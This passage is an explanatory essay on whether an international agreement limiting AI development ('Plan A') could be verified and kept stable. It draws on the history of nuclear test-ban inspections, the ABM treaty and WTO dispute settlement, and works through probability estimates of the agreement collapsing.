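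1 − (45 × 44 × 43) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.28

Four extra inspections, for a total of seven, would raise the chance from 28% to 55%. We can't tell from this calculation whether either chance is high enough, because that depends on how much harm an undetected test would do, how much the Soviet Union would lose if caught, and what the United States would gain from the ban.

The actual numbers also came from bargaining. In 1961 Washington had asked for as many as twenty inspections a year, but it lowered its demand as seismology improved and the talks went on. Khrushchev believed American contacts had told his side that about three would be acceptable. President Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where critics thought even seven were too few.

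In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a history of nuclear verification, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that such disputes were fundamentally political, because people who disagreed about the value of arms control also disagreed about how much evidence it required. Better instruments could reduce technical uncertainty without settling these disagreements. In *War on the Rocks*, Daley expects a similar problem with AI, because limits on what inspectors may see leave some uncertainty that domestic opponents can use to demand more access, which would expose more secrets.

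In 1988, Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, said verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Daley's warning agreement might meet this standard even if inspectors took two months to find an undeclared run. The MIRI draft would fail it if someone had already moved a prohibited model out of the building. Preferably before knowing which country had committed a violation, politicians would still have to decide which violations were significant.

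### A bargain that one party no longer wants

Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken its obligations but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting them. The history of arms control supports him. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice, because it wanted missile defences that the treaty prohibited, and better inspections would not have changed that. Inspections in Argentina and Brazil succeeded after both governments had lost interest in a bomb.

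Still, verification can keep unfounded suspicion from undermining an agreement that both sides want. It also makes secret cheating riskier, which gives a dissatisfied government more reason to leave openly.

Plan A's bargain may be hard to keep attractive to both countries. It gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Kokotajlo replies that the United States would keep its lead in compute, and that negotiators could change the terms if they seemed too generous. But even terms that were fair at signing might not stay fair, because the United States could not take back the algorithms once China had learned them, and China would then have less to lose by leaving.

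Friedman's other objection is that the parties would still have to trust baselines, inspectors and judges. This objection is strongest for the judges. In one episode of *AI 2040*, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider it safe but American regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries ban it. The critique of the scenario calls this half a deal because it has no procedure, such as the World Trade Organization's dispute system, for settling disputes before the parties resort to destruction.

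Kokotajlo responded that his team would welcome a better procedure, and that even open bargaining with good information would improve on the present situation. He compares Plan A to the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials worked together constantly without trusting each other. A dispute panel for AI would be useful while both governments wanted it to work, but either could probably disable it. The World Trade Organization's appeals body, for example, stopped working in December 2019 because the United States refused to approve new judges.

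The AI Futures Project doesn't claim that its deal would last. Friedman reports that the authors see roughly a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6% a year:

1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 0.063

By the same calculation, the chance of collapse or serious impairment within five years would be about 28%. The real risk would probably change with elections and the value of cheating. In the failures the team imagines, monitoring often works, but regulators defer to companies or approve systems they should have rejected, or a leader decides to go ahead and dares others to stop him. The team also thinks a complete pause could plausibly collapse within about a decade. It proposes making the new compute destructible and using the time for safety research, so that a later race would at least start with better knowledge.

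*Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that reliable lie detectors could make the deal more stable, since a leader who planned to cheat would need an excuse for refusing a test. The tests might expose a secret project, but they would not help against a leader who openly says that the agreement no longer serves the country.

Friedman would start with narrow obligations, reversible concessions, outside dispute resolution and withdrawal periods. A withdrawal period would help only if the chips stayed under inspection until it ended. If a government could use 100,000 H100-class chips freely from the day it gave six months' notice, it could finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP about two months before the notice period ended.
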